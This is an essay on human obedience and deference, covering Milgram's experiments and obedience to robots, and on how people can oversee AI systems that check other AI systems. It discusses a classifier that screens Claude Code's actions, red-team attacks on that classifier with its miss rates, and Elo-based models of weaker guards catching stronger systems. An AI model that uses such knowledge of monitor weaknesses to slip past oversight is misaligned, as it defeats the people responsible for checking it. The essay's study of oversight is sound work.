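# Human deference to authority and the problem of overseeing a highly capable AI overseer

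## Authority, deference and the question of who checks the checker

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because of who or what it comes from. People defer to doctors, auditors and judges, usually with good reason, and many now defer to artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. Psychologists have mostly studied how deference goes wrong, philosophers when it is justified, and economists how people can monitor those they depend on. These subjects now bear on one another because organisations have begun to use AI systems to check work, including the work of other AI systems. Someone then has to check the AI systems doing the checking, and may well be less capable than they are.

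### Obedience, deference and reliance

A person obeys when she does what an authority demands, even against her own judgement or values. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), adds that she must do it because the authority said so. A clerk who rejects a claim that she would have rejected anyway has not, in this sense, obeyed her manager, even if the manager ordered it. Deference means accepting an authority's judgement. A person can obey without deferring, as when a soldier carries out an order he thinks foolish, or defer without obeying, as when a patient fully accepts a diagnosis but declines the treatment. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks on an experimenter's word, mainly concern obedience, whereas much of what goes wrong between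 people and machines is deference.

Authority divides along the same line. A practical authority gives directives, which are reasons to act. An epistemic authority gives judgements, which are reasons to believe, as a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe that one has a disease. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a practical authority's directive also excludes some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, when a manager assigns a task, the employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient no longer counts, but the fact that the task is dangerous or immoral may lie outside the manager's authority and still count in full. The encyclopedia also distinguishes authority that people merely accept from authority that is legitimate. In what follows, an authority is any source that people treat as entitled to direct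 their actions or beliefs, whether or not it is legitimate.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. A source is an epistemic authority for a person, in some domain and at some time, if she correctly believes it is able and prepared to help her reach her goals of knowledge there, and if it has that ability because it is in a much better position to know. Authority is therefore relative to the person, so a tax adviser is an authority for a novelist but not for another tax adviser. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can qualify. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would rule out most software. Others, including Lange, hold that it need only be in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. Lange takes this view partly because some AI systems already fill the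 role. The dispute matters less for oversight than it might seem, because people can defer to a system that fails either test.

Reliance is weaker than deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people do not usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as epistemic authorities, because these have no expertise, judgement or responsibility; people trust them as far as experience warrants. The difference shows when the output is surprising. People blame the clock if it reads noon at dusk, but they tend to doubt themselves when a specialist contradicts them. They respond to AI systems in both ways. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes stances ranging from instrumental reliance to near-total deference, depending on the task, the domain and the user's expertise. It also cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people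 who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer is a person, institution or AI system whose task is both to check another's work and to correct or stop it when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when risks call for it, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. By that measure, signing off on every decision is evidence of effective oversight only if it improves some of those decisions.

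In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four things a human overseer must have to be effective: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. It covers two separate things, information and competence. An overseer may have the whole file but lack the competence to judge it, or be an excellent judge who sees only a one-line summary.

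Causal power means being able to change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or an office where nobody acts on the overseer's objections. The form this power takes depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, but the overseer of a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault.

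An overseer must also control her own conduct and want the right result. Boredom can defeat self-control. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, oversight fails even when the watcher is conscientious. Coercion can defeat it too. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) observes that when an overseer is threatened, another agent steers what she does. Fitting intentions give an overseer a reason to use her power. An official whose office judges her only by the number of files she closes can stop a bad decision but has little motive to do so.

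Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Their argument is conceptual and does not settle how much knowledge or power is enough in a given post. It does explain the problem with what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and they take the blame for outcomes they could not have changed.

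### Two questions about one office

A public agency that pays disability benefits might use an AI system to read each application, with its medical reports and earnings records, and decide whether to grant the claim. A second AI system would check the decision against the file and either pass it or send it back. An official would then sign the decisions that passed, giving them legal effect. This work is typical of what institutions do. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Leonid Hurwicz used the verification of Social Security claims to show what it takes to put a law into practice.

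The official may not check the decisions she signs. She has the file and can refuse to sign, but refusing takes time and an explanation, and nearly every decision that reaches her is sound. One likely failure is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Whether she does this depends on her, her workload and the design of her screen.

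Even a perfectly diligent official would not solve the separate problem of who checks the reviewing system. Suppose that both AI systems misread certificates from one clinic. The official would see a few wrong refusals a month, each looking like any other refusal, and no single file would reveal the pattern. Someone would have to compare outcomes across thousands of claims or study which refusals are overturned on appeal. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers: people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who monitor the system's behaviour over time and retrain it, and people who enforce the rules. But the people or systems in any added layer can also fail, and it is not obvious where the chain should end. Economists have a body of theory on this question.

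The question "who will guard the guards themselves?" (*quis custodiet ipsos custodes*) comes from Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, where the guards are men a husband sets to watch his wife. *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment* (Sosin, 2000) records a continuing dispute over whether Juvenal wrote the longer version of the passage, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899. Some five centuries before Juvenal, in a discussion of drunkenness in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) contrasts the two views, treating Juvenal's as pessimistic and Glaucon's as optimistic.

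Reducing the risk from human deference can make the question of who oversees an AI overseer more pressing, as a recent change to Claude Code shows. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before acting. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI component, a classifier, examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the reasons for the change. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request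 with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The figures come from Anthropic, which tested its own product in an artificial setting where the testers had none of their own code at risk. They also measure only the share of bad commands each checker caught. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate alongside the result. Still, the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain, and the testers' record on the commands the classifier missed is directly relevant to the benefits office. They refused only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the bad commands. On these numbers, a human signature after the machine's check would have added very little.

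Anthropic therefore had a reason to let the classifier do the checking instead of the user, but it then had to ask how reliable the classifier was. It had the safety firm Apollo Research attack the classifier with synthetic cases, and after repairs the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. The company still advises users to review the program's actions when the stakes are high, which leaves those cases to users even though they did worse than the classifier in the company's study.

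### Why a capability gap makes checking harder

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express it in Elo points, the scale that chess players use for ratings. They treat oversight as a game in which a guard tries to catch an opponent that tries to slip past. If the guard's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

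1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning. Its chance falls to about 24% with a deficit of 200 points and about 9% with a deficit of 400. These ratings measure skill at the particular game. Engels and colleagues score general ability separately, because a system can be far stronger overall and only a little better at evading a given check. They also study a proposal to bridge large gaps in ability step by step, with a trusted system overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next.

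Ordinary supervision depends on the supervisor's ability to redo the work. A senior caseworker who doubts a trainee can decide a sample of the trainee's files again, and where their answers differ, the trainee is probably wrong. When the supervisor is checking a system more capable than she is, the mistake is more likely to be hers. Suppose the system is right on 96 claims in 100 and the official checking it is right on 90, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 13 claims in 100, and she will be wrong on nearly 10 of those. If she overrides the system whenever they disagree, she makes the office's decisions worse, but if she never overrides it, her review has no effect. She needs a way to tell which three or four of the disagreements are the system's mistakes, and she can't do that just by deciding the claims again herself.

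In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), writing about settings such as chemical plants and flight decks, noted that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. The computer can decide faster than the operator and take more into account, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant uses the computer because human judgement is not adequate, Bainbridge asked, whose decision should prevail when the two differ? She called the monitor's task impossible, which is too strong as a general rule, because some mistakes are much easier to see than to avoid. For example, an official can tell from the date stamp that a system was wrong to refuse a claim as late. Sterz and colleagues also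 point to studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems. Bainbridge's argument holds best where the right answer depends on weighing many things at once, as an assessment of disability often does.

The gap can widen over time as human overseers become less skilled. Bainbridge observed that people lose skills they do not use, and that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on what they had learned as manual operators. An official who joins the benefits agency after the AI systems are introduced may never have decided a claim.

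A long run of good decisions is the best reason to trust a system, but it also stops people from checking it. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor poorly once the machinery had worked acceptably for a long period, and she asked who would notice if the alarm system itself failed. In the study for Anthropic, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests, though fatigue could explain some of the drop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a similar drift over months in an earlier Anthropic study. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience.

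Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the agency decides 250 claims a week and gets ten wrong, and the reviewing system sends back nine of those ten and nothing else. The official receives 241 decisions, one of which is wrong. If she signs them all unread, she will be right 99.6% of the time, and an observer could hardly tell her week's work from that of a colleague who studied every page.

Lange adds that because a system's overall success is so visible, a user may assume it has already taken her own reasons into account. The official who notices something odd in a claimant's letter assumes that two AI systems have read it too, and does not pursue it. If the oddity was a sign of a mistake and the claimant does not appeal, the wrong decision enters the record as a correct one, which makes the record look slightly better to next year's official.

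## Why people obey a person in authority

An official who spots a mistake may still sign the decision if someone above her wants it signed. Most of the experimental evidence on this kind of pressure goes back to experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first of them. Psychologists broadly agree about how many of Milgram's participants obeyed, but they still disagree about why.

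### Milgram's procedure

Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, among them postal clerks, engineers and labourers, and paid each of them $4.50 to take part in what he called a study of memory. Each man met another apparent volunteer, who was really an accountant trained for the part. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that role. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, took both men to an adjoining room, strapped the learner into a chair and attached an electrode to his wrist.

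The participant then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was a fake, but the experimenter gave the participant a real 45-volt shock to convince him it worked. The participant tested the learner on pairs of words and had to punish every wrong answer with a shock one step stronger than the last. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that.

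When a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, or prods, starting with "Please continue." If that failed, he said "The experiment requires that you continue," then "It is absolutely essential that you continue," and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the participant still refused, the session ended. The participant faced no penalty for leaving, and the experimenter had told him that he would keep the money whatever happened.

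Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1% of participants to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Most were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling or stuttering, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that he wanted it to stop, yet he followed every instruction to the end.

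Many of these men obeyed without deferring to the experimenter's judgement, since they said aloud that what they were doing was wrong and did it anyway. Deference may also have contributed to the obedience. When a participant asked whether the learner might suffer lasting injury, the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, and a man who believed this had accepted the experimenter's judgement about the danger.

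### What changed the result

Milgram went on to run 23 versions of the experiment, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts, well below the experiments' famous 65%. The table gives some of the paper's counts. In the baseline version, the participant could hear the learner cry out from the next room.

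| What Milgram changed | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (voice baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Another person gave the shocks while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
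| Two fellow teachers urged the participant on | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Experimenter left, with orders to continue | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant chose the shock level himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

In one of the two versions they left out, the learner wanted the shocks to continue, but the experimenter said to stop. All 20 participants obeyed the experimenter and stopped.

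To separate the influences, Nick Haslam and colleagues coded each version on 14 features and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of going to 450 volts when the others stay fixed. Eight features made a reliable difference. By the published coefficients, the odds fell to about a sixteenth when the experimenter gave no instruction to raise the shocks, and to about a twelfth when fellow teachers refused. They fell to less than a seventh when experimenters disagreed, or when the participant and learner had a personal tie, and to about a third when the experimenter was absent. Participants also obeyed less when they were physically closer to the learner, while having someone else give the shocks multiplied the odds by about nine.

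The eighth result is odd because obedience was higher when a fellow participant was in charge than when a scientist was. The three psychologists suspect a statistical artefact, because the versions with a peer in charge also differed in other ways, and the raw figures show no such effect. Still, 11 of 20 people went to 450 volts on the instructions of someone they took for another volunteer, so scientific credentials may matter less than textbooks suggest. The prestige of the setting made no reliable difference either.

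Several of the strongest effects in the regression rest on a single version of the experiment with 20 or 40 people, because Milgram varied whatever interested him at the time and never built a systematic design. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of rebellious peers from anything else peculiar to the one version that had them.

A later experiment casts some doubt on that effect. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open teaching text, seeing someone else refuse did not make Burger's participants less obedient. His setup differed from Milgram's, in which two colleagues defied the experimenter during a much longer session, and it could not detect refusals above 150 volts. Even so, his result is a reason not to treat the drop from 25 to 4 as a general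 law about how dissent affects obedience.

### The agentic state

Milgram's own explanation, set out in a book in 1974, was that people have two modes of acting. Normally they direct their own behaviour, but under an authority they can enter what he called the agentic state, in which they act as the instrument of another person's will and do not feel responsible for the result. (The term has nothing to do with "agentic" AI.)

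The 37 out of 40 who carried on while someone else gave the shocks fit this idea, but they also fit the simpler idea that people find it easier to do harm indirectly. Milgram's more direct evidence was mixed. He asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had defied the experimenter mostly blamed themselves, while those who had obeyed to the end blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. If they had felt like mere instruments, they should have given him most of the blame. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, reply that participants answered afterwards, when they had had time to reproach themselves, and may have felt quite different while the experiment was running. That is possible, but it also means that these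 ratings cannot support the theory.

Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* raises the more basic objection that a theory about the situation cannot explain why some people in the same situation refused. The article reviews a book by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar, who has revived Milgram's idea with laboratory studies and interviews of people who took part in mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda. One of her measures does not depend on asking people whom they blame. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they feel that they caused the tone, and in several studies this effect weakened when someone had ordered them to act. Obeying therefore seems to change how an action feels, but this does not show whether that feeling makes people obey or only comes with obeying.

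Grzyb and Dolinski tried to test the role of responsibility directly. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" only examined the learner and never taught. A participant who had taught the learner might feel partly to blame for the mistakes and be less willing to punish them. They ran 80 people in Poland through a shortened procedure that ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Half first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, and the other half examined a learner who had studied alone. Among those who only examined the learner, 90% went to the last switch, compared with 77.5% of those who had also taught.

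The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight effect in the other direction to a large one in the predicted direction. Participants who had taught needed more prodding, and that difference was significant. The two psychologists read the results together as support for their view, which is a generous interpretation. They did not ask participants how responsible they felt, so even a clear difference might have arisen because participants liked the learner better after working with him.

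### Engaged followership

The main rival theory comes from Alexander Haslam (a different researcher from the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher. They argue that the participants were still using their own judgement and went on because they believed in what the experimenter was doing. Haslam, Reicher and Birney call this engaged followership in *Questioning authority*. People continue to the extent that they identify with the experimenter and the science he represents, and stop to the extent that they identify with the learner.

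Their best evidence is that participants nearly always refused the last of the experimenter's four prods, the only one that is plainly a command. "Yes I do have a choice," one participant answered, and stopped. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) adds that in Burger's replication everyone who heard the fourth prod refused. But these people had already resisted three other prods, so they may have been the ones who would have refused anything. Alexander Haslam and his co-workers therefore ran a study in which different people heard different prods. The order was again the least effective, and the appeal to what the experiment required was the most effective.

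Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, object that the study of separate prods took place online and that nobody in it had to hurt anyone. They also argue that a polite request from a superior can feel like a command. They are less convincing when they say that the fourth prod provoked people because it broke a promise that they could leave at any time. They gave their own participants that promise at least three times, but Milgram's 1963 paper mentions only an assurance about payment.

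The theory also predicts which versions of the experiment should produce the most obedience. Haslam and Reicher had observers read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimate how far each would lead participants to identify with the experimenter or the learner. The estimates correlated well with actual obedience. In the 2015 study, 14 professional actors went through a restaging in character without knowing what awaited them, and those who identified more with the experimenter gave stronger shocks. But Haslam and Reicher's observers were mostly psychologists and psychology students, who might well see an experimenter's side. Their estimate for one important version also didn't fit the theory. When the learner complained of heart trouble, they expected participants to identify more with him than with the experimenter, yet 26 of the 40 participants went to 450 volts.

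Newer experiments give the theory less support. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar had 70 people in Belgium take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. Each person heard 96 instructions over headphones, 64 of them to give a shock, and could press either of two keys. When Le and Caspar later divided the participants into those who identified more and less with the experimenter, the two groups disobeyed about equally often. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) removed the noble cause by presenting the session as a commercial marketing test. People obeyed just as much as when they thought they were serving science.

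None of these studies recreated Milgram's laboratory. In Belgium the victims had agreed to the strength of the shocks, and the participants swapped roles halfway through. The orders were recorded, so nobody had to refuse an experimenter in person. This would matter a good deal if Milgram's participants obeyed because the experimenter was sitting behind them.

### Confrontation, disbelief and coercion

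Milgram noticed that his participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Russell and Künstler later built an explanation on this, arguing that people continued because stopping meant an open clash. Künstler grouped the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to confront the experimenter in order to stop. Grzyb and Dolinski report that the completion rate averaged 54.61% in versions that required a confrontation and 11.25% in those that did not.

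The gap is striking, but some of the low figures would fit any theory. When participants chose the shock level themselves, they had nobody to confront, but they also had no order to obey. The versions in which the experimenter left the room are a better test because they removed his presence but not his instructions. In one of these, nine of 40 participants continued to the highest shock, and in another, where he left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did. Both figures are well below the baseline. Engaged followership can also explain the drop, if people identify less with someone who has left the room, and Milgram's data cannot distinguish this explanation from a reluctance to confront the experimenter.

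Another possible explanation is that many participants did not believe the shocks were real. Milgram thought that nearly all of them did. When he asked his first group how painful the last shocks had been, the average answer was 13.42 out of 14. But in his questionnaires, participants who said they had fully believed they were causing pain had obeyed less than those who had doubts. Disbelief may therefore have raised the obedience rates Milgram reported. Obedience may also have led participants to claim disbelief, since a man who had just gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to decide that he had never believed the shocks were real. The sociologists Hollander and Turowetz studied interviews recorded after the sessions and found that participants explained themselves in a wide variety of ways, which is hard to reconcile with a single motive. The Belgian experiments, which used real shocks,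 show that people will follow orders to hurt someone even when there is no deception, though the shocks were far milder than those labelled on Milgram's machine.

Kaposi, in *Please continue*, studied tapes of 140 sessions and found that the experimenter used the first, polite prod far more than the other three combined, and that people nearly always carried on after hearing it. The experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire or bully participants, and when he tried to argue, they tended to walk out. In one session, a participant who had just given a 405-volt shock and heard nothing from the learner asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and the participant gave the next shock. Kaposi describes such replies as a kind of hidden violence against the participant. Whether or not one accepts that description, the experimenter did not discuss the participant's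 worry, so the participant had to decide, with no new information, whether to give the next shock.

Kaposi and a colleague, David Sumeghy, later studied 136 recordings to see whether participants conducted the memory test properly, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. They checked each shock against the five steps that the experimenter had prescribed: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever, and read out the correct answer. Participants who went to 450 volts broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, and none followed it throughout. Those who eventually quit broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. The most common violation among the fully obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he could not hear it.

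Someone who harms another person for the sake of science might be expected to follow the experiment's rules more carefully. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the experiment had stopped being a legitimate study in any real sense, and that the experimenter's silence about the violations amounted to coercion. Violations were rare early in a session and rose sharply once the learner protested loudly. Only the obedient participants went through all of the later stages, so part of the gap between them and the quitters may reflect how far each group got. Kaposi and Sumeghy also accept that the recordings do not show whether a participant was frightened or forgetful. But the figure for the obedient group does not depend on the comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were committed research assistants.

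These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes imply. A participant could admire science, doubt that the learner was badly hurt and dread an argument, all at the same time. The useful findings for someone designing oversight are the circumstances that changed people's behaviour, and most of these effects hold whichever explanation is right.

### Checking a superior

Milgram's participants had much of what an overseer needs. They could hear that something was wrong and risked only an awkward moment by stopping it, but most people in the baseline version did not stop. The official in the benefits office is better placed in some ways, since she has time to think and probably a rule book. But she also has to worry about her career, unlike Milgram's volunteers, who only had to contradict a stranger.

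Many participants in Milgram's experiment protested and asked questions, then pressed the next switch. The number of concerns that staff raise is therefore a poor measure of an office's checks, because people can object and still carry on. An office would do better to make each concern halt the decision until someone has answered it, so that continuing takes effort and stopping takes none. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes a medical technician who objected firmly. At 210 volts, she told the experimenter that they should not continue because the learner had a heart condition. A reviewer who can cite an agreed ground for refusal needs less courage to object, because the disagreement is less personal.

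The timing of an objection also matters. Alexander Haslam and colleagues cite an analysis by the psychologist Dominic Packer, who found that participants were most likely to break off when the learner protested hardest, notably at 150 volts. Each switch after that was only slightly worse than the last, and a participant who had passed 150 found it harder to justify stopping at 165, even to himself. Someone who reviews a superior's decisions over months faces the same gradual escalation, and would do well to decide beforehand what she will not approve.

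Distance from her manager should help the official resist him. If she can send a doubtful file to another department, she does not have to refuse him face to face. She could also record her own decision before she learns what he wants. When participants chose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 went to 450 volts, which suggests that it is worth recording what people would do unprompted, although a claim form conveys harm less vividly than a scream does.

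Adding another person in authority helps only if that person is willing to disagree. In one version of his experiment, Milgram used two experimenters who did not contradict each other, one of whom took the learner's place in the chair. Thirteen of 20 participants still went to the end. When the two experimenters gave opposite orders, the number fell to four. A second approver who always agrees with the first is therefore likely to add little, and could make things worse by making refusal look eccentric. Dissent from colleagues may also protect a reviewer, but Burger's result is a reason not to design a system that depends on it.

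In Milgram's experiments, 37 out of 40 people went on when someone else gave the shocks. This is the most uncomfortable result for the benefits office, because an official who signs what others have decided is in a similar position. She carries out one step of the process and knows the claimant only as a name on a file. Milgram's results suggest bringing her closer to the people her signature affects, for instance by having her speak to some of the claimants whose refusals she approves.

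Two hospital studies are closer to ordinary oversight than any of Milgram's experiments. In a 1966 study, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues telephoned 22 nurses, posing as a doctor none of them knew, and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In a similar 1977 study, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson used a drug the nurses knew well and let them consult one another. Only two of 18 were ready to give it. Because the second study changed both conditions, nobody can tell how much of the drop in obedience came from knowing the drug and how much from being able to ask a colleague.

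## Whether people obey machines as they obey people

The nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a stranger's voice on the telephone, so an authority does not have to be present, or even genuine, to be obeyed. In studies that replaced the person in authority with a machine, people followed a single rule or a short series of instructions about as often from a machine as from a person. In long, tedious sessions, they stopped obeying sooner when a machine was in charge.

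### A rule that costs money

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 977 Americans did the "coins task" with no robot involved. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth $0.10 each, and one coin disappeared every second. Participants could press a "Stop" button at any time and keep whatever was left. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed from a minus to a plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule or pressured participants to follow it, and breaking it harmed no one.

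Half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another user of the recruitment website Prolific had chosen it. About as many people followed ChatGPT's rule (64.3%) as followed the person's (63.9%), though the researchers had expected more people to follow the person's. A second test, which checked whether the two rates were close enough to count as equal, ruled out a gap of more than 6.7 percentage points.

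The finding is solid, but it may reveal little about AI. In related work by the same group, compliance hardly changed whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. If people follow a rule whoever made it, the 64.3% reflects their respect for rules rather than for ChatGPT. The experiment did not include a rule without an author, such as one picked at random, so it did not measure how much ChatGPT's name added to compliance. Compliance also cost participants less than it appears, because the researchers paid each of them for only one of the study's four parts, chosen at random.

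Participants also rated how close they felt to the rule setter, on a scale from 1 to 11. They felt closer to other Prolific users (5.7 on average) than to ChatGPT (3.9). If people obey those they identify with, as the theory of engaged followership holds, they should have obeyed ChatGPT less, but the two rates were the same. Participants were also asked what they would do if various shares of other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. In those answers, each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance, for both rule setters. In the coins task itself, people who felt close to the rule setter complied slightly more often, but chance could explain the difference. Suri and colleagues call psychological distance a key mechanism, which is a stronger claim than these results support. They also measured closeness after the task, so some people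 may have felt closer to the rule setter because they had just followed the rule.

### Robots that press people to continue

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński had a robot give the orders in a shortened version of Milgram's experiment that ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Eighteen of 20 people obeyed the robot to the end, and 18 of 20 obeyed a professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot stopped at the eighth.

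With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The procedure also ended at the point where Milgram's participants had been most likely to stop. Nearly everyone obeys up to that point, which leaves little room for people to obey a robot less than they obey a professor.

At the University of Manitoba, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, pressed people to continue a task that was boring rather than harmful. Participants changed image file names from .jpg to .png by hand for up to 80 minutes. Two of the researchers describe the sessions in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to leave, the experimenter used prods modelled on Milgram's, such as "It's essential that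 you continue." Half the participants had an actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and 86% of them stayed to the end. The others had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, and 46% of them stayed.

Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on despite thinking it might be broken. These participants obeyed the robot without deferring to it, since people are unlikely to trust the judgement of a machine they think is faulty.

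Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) tested robots with other bodies in a follow-up, *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, and again found that about half the participants continued. They found no effect from the robot's body or from whether participants thought it was acting on its own. They suggest that the status people give the robot may matter more.

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), Haring, Satterfield and colleagues also varied the robot's body. Participants searched for targets in blurry radar images, and a coach urged them to keep practising when they asked to stop. The coach was a person, a Nao or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with the human coach and less than 10 with a robot. A second study added a larger robot, Baxter, and used participants accustomed to a strict chain of command.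 These participants continued for about 27.6 minutes with a person and between 8 and 11 with the robots. It made little difference how human the robot looked, or whether it was in the room or on a video screen.

The human coach in the first study used the same script as the robots and ignored any question it did not cover, so better conversation cannot explain why people stayed longer with her. But she was one of the researchers, and each combination of coach and setting had only ten participants.

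Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, returned to boring work and found a smaller gap between person and robot. A humanoid robot kept 63% of participants at the task, and a person kept 75%. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, which a manager who looked only at how many people stayed would miss.

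Embarrassment may explain some of this pattern. If Milgram's participants continued partly because stopping meant an open confrontation, a small plastic robot should be easier to disobey, since few people would feel rude walking out on it. The coins task involved no confrontation, and it made no difference who or what set the rule. The Polish result is harder to explain this way, because participants had to defy the robot in person and hardly any did, though that session was short and ended early. None of these experiments was designed to test this explanation.

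Putting a robot in charge may even reduce its influence. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports an experiment in which a robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks, such as recalling items in a sequence. The volunteers were more open to persuasion when a human researcher ran the session than when Pepper did. Persuasion is closer to deference than to obedience, so an organisation that wants staff to weigh a machine's advice may not want to present the machine as their boss.

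### Giving orders to a machine

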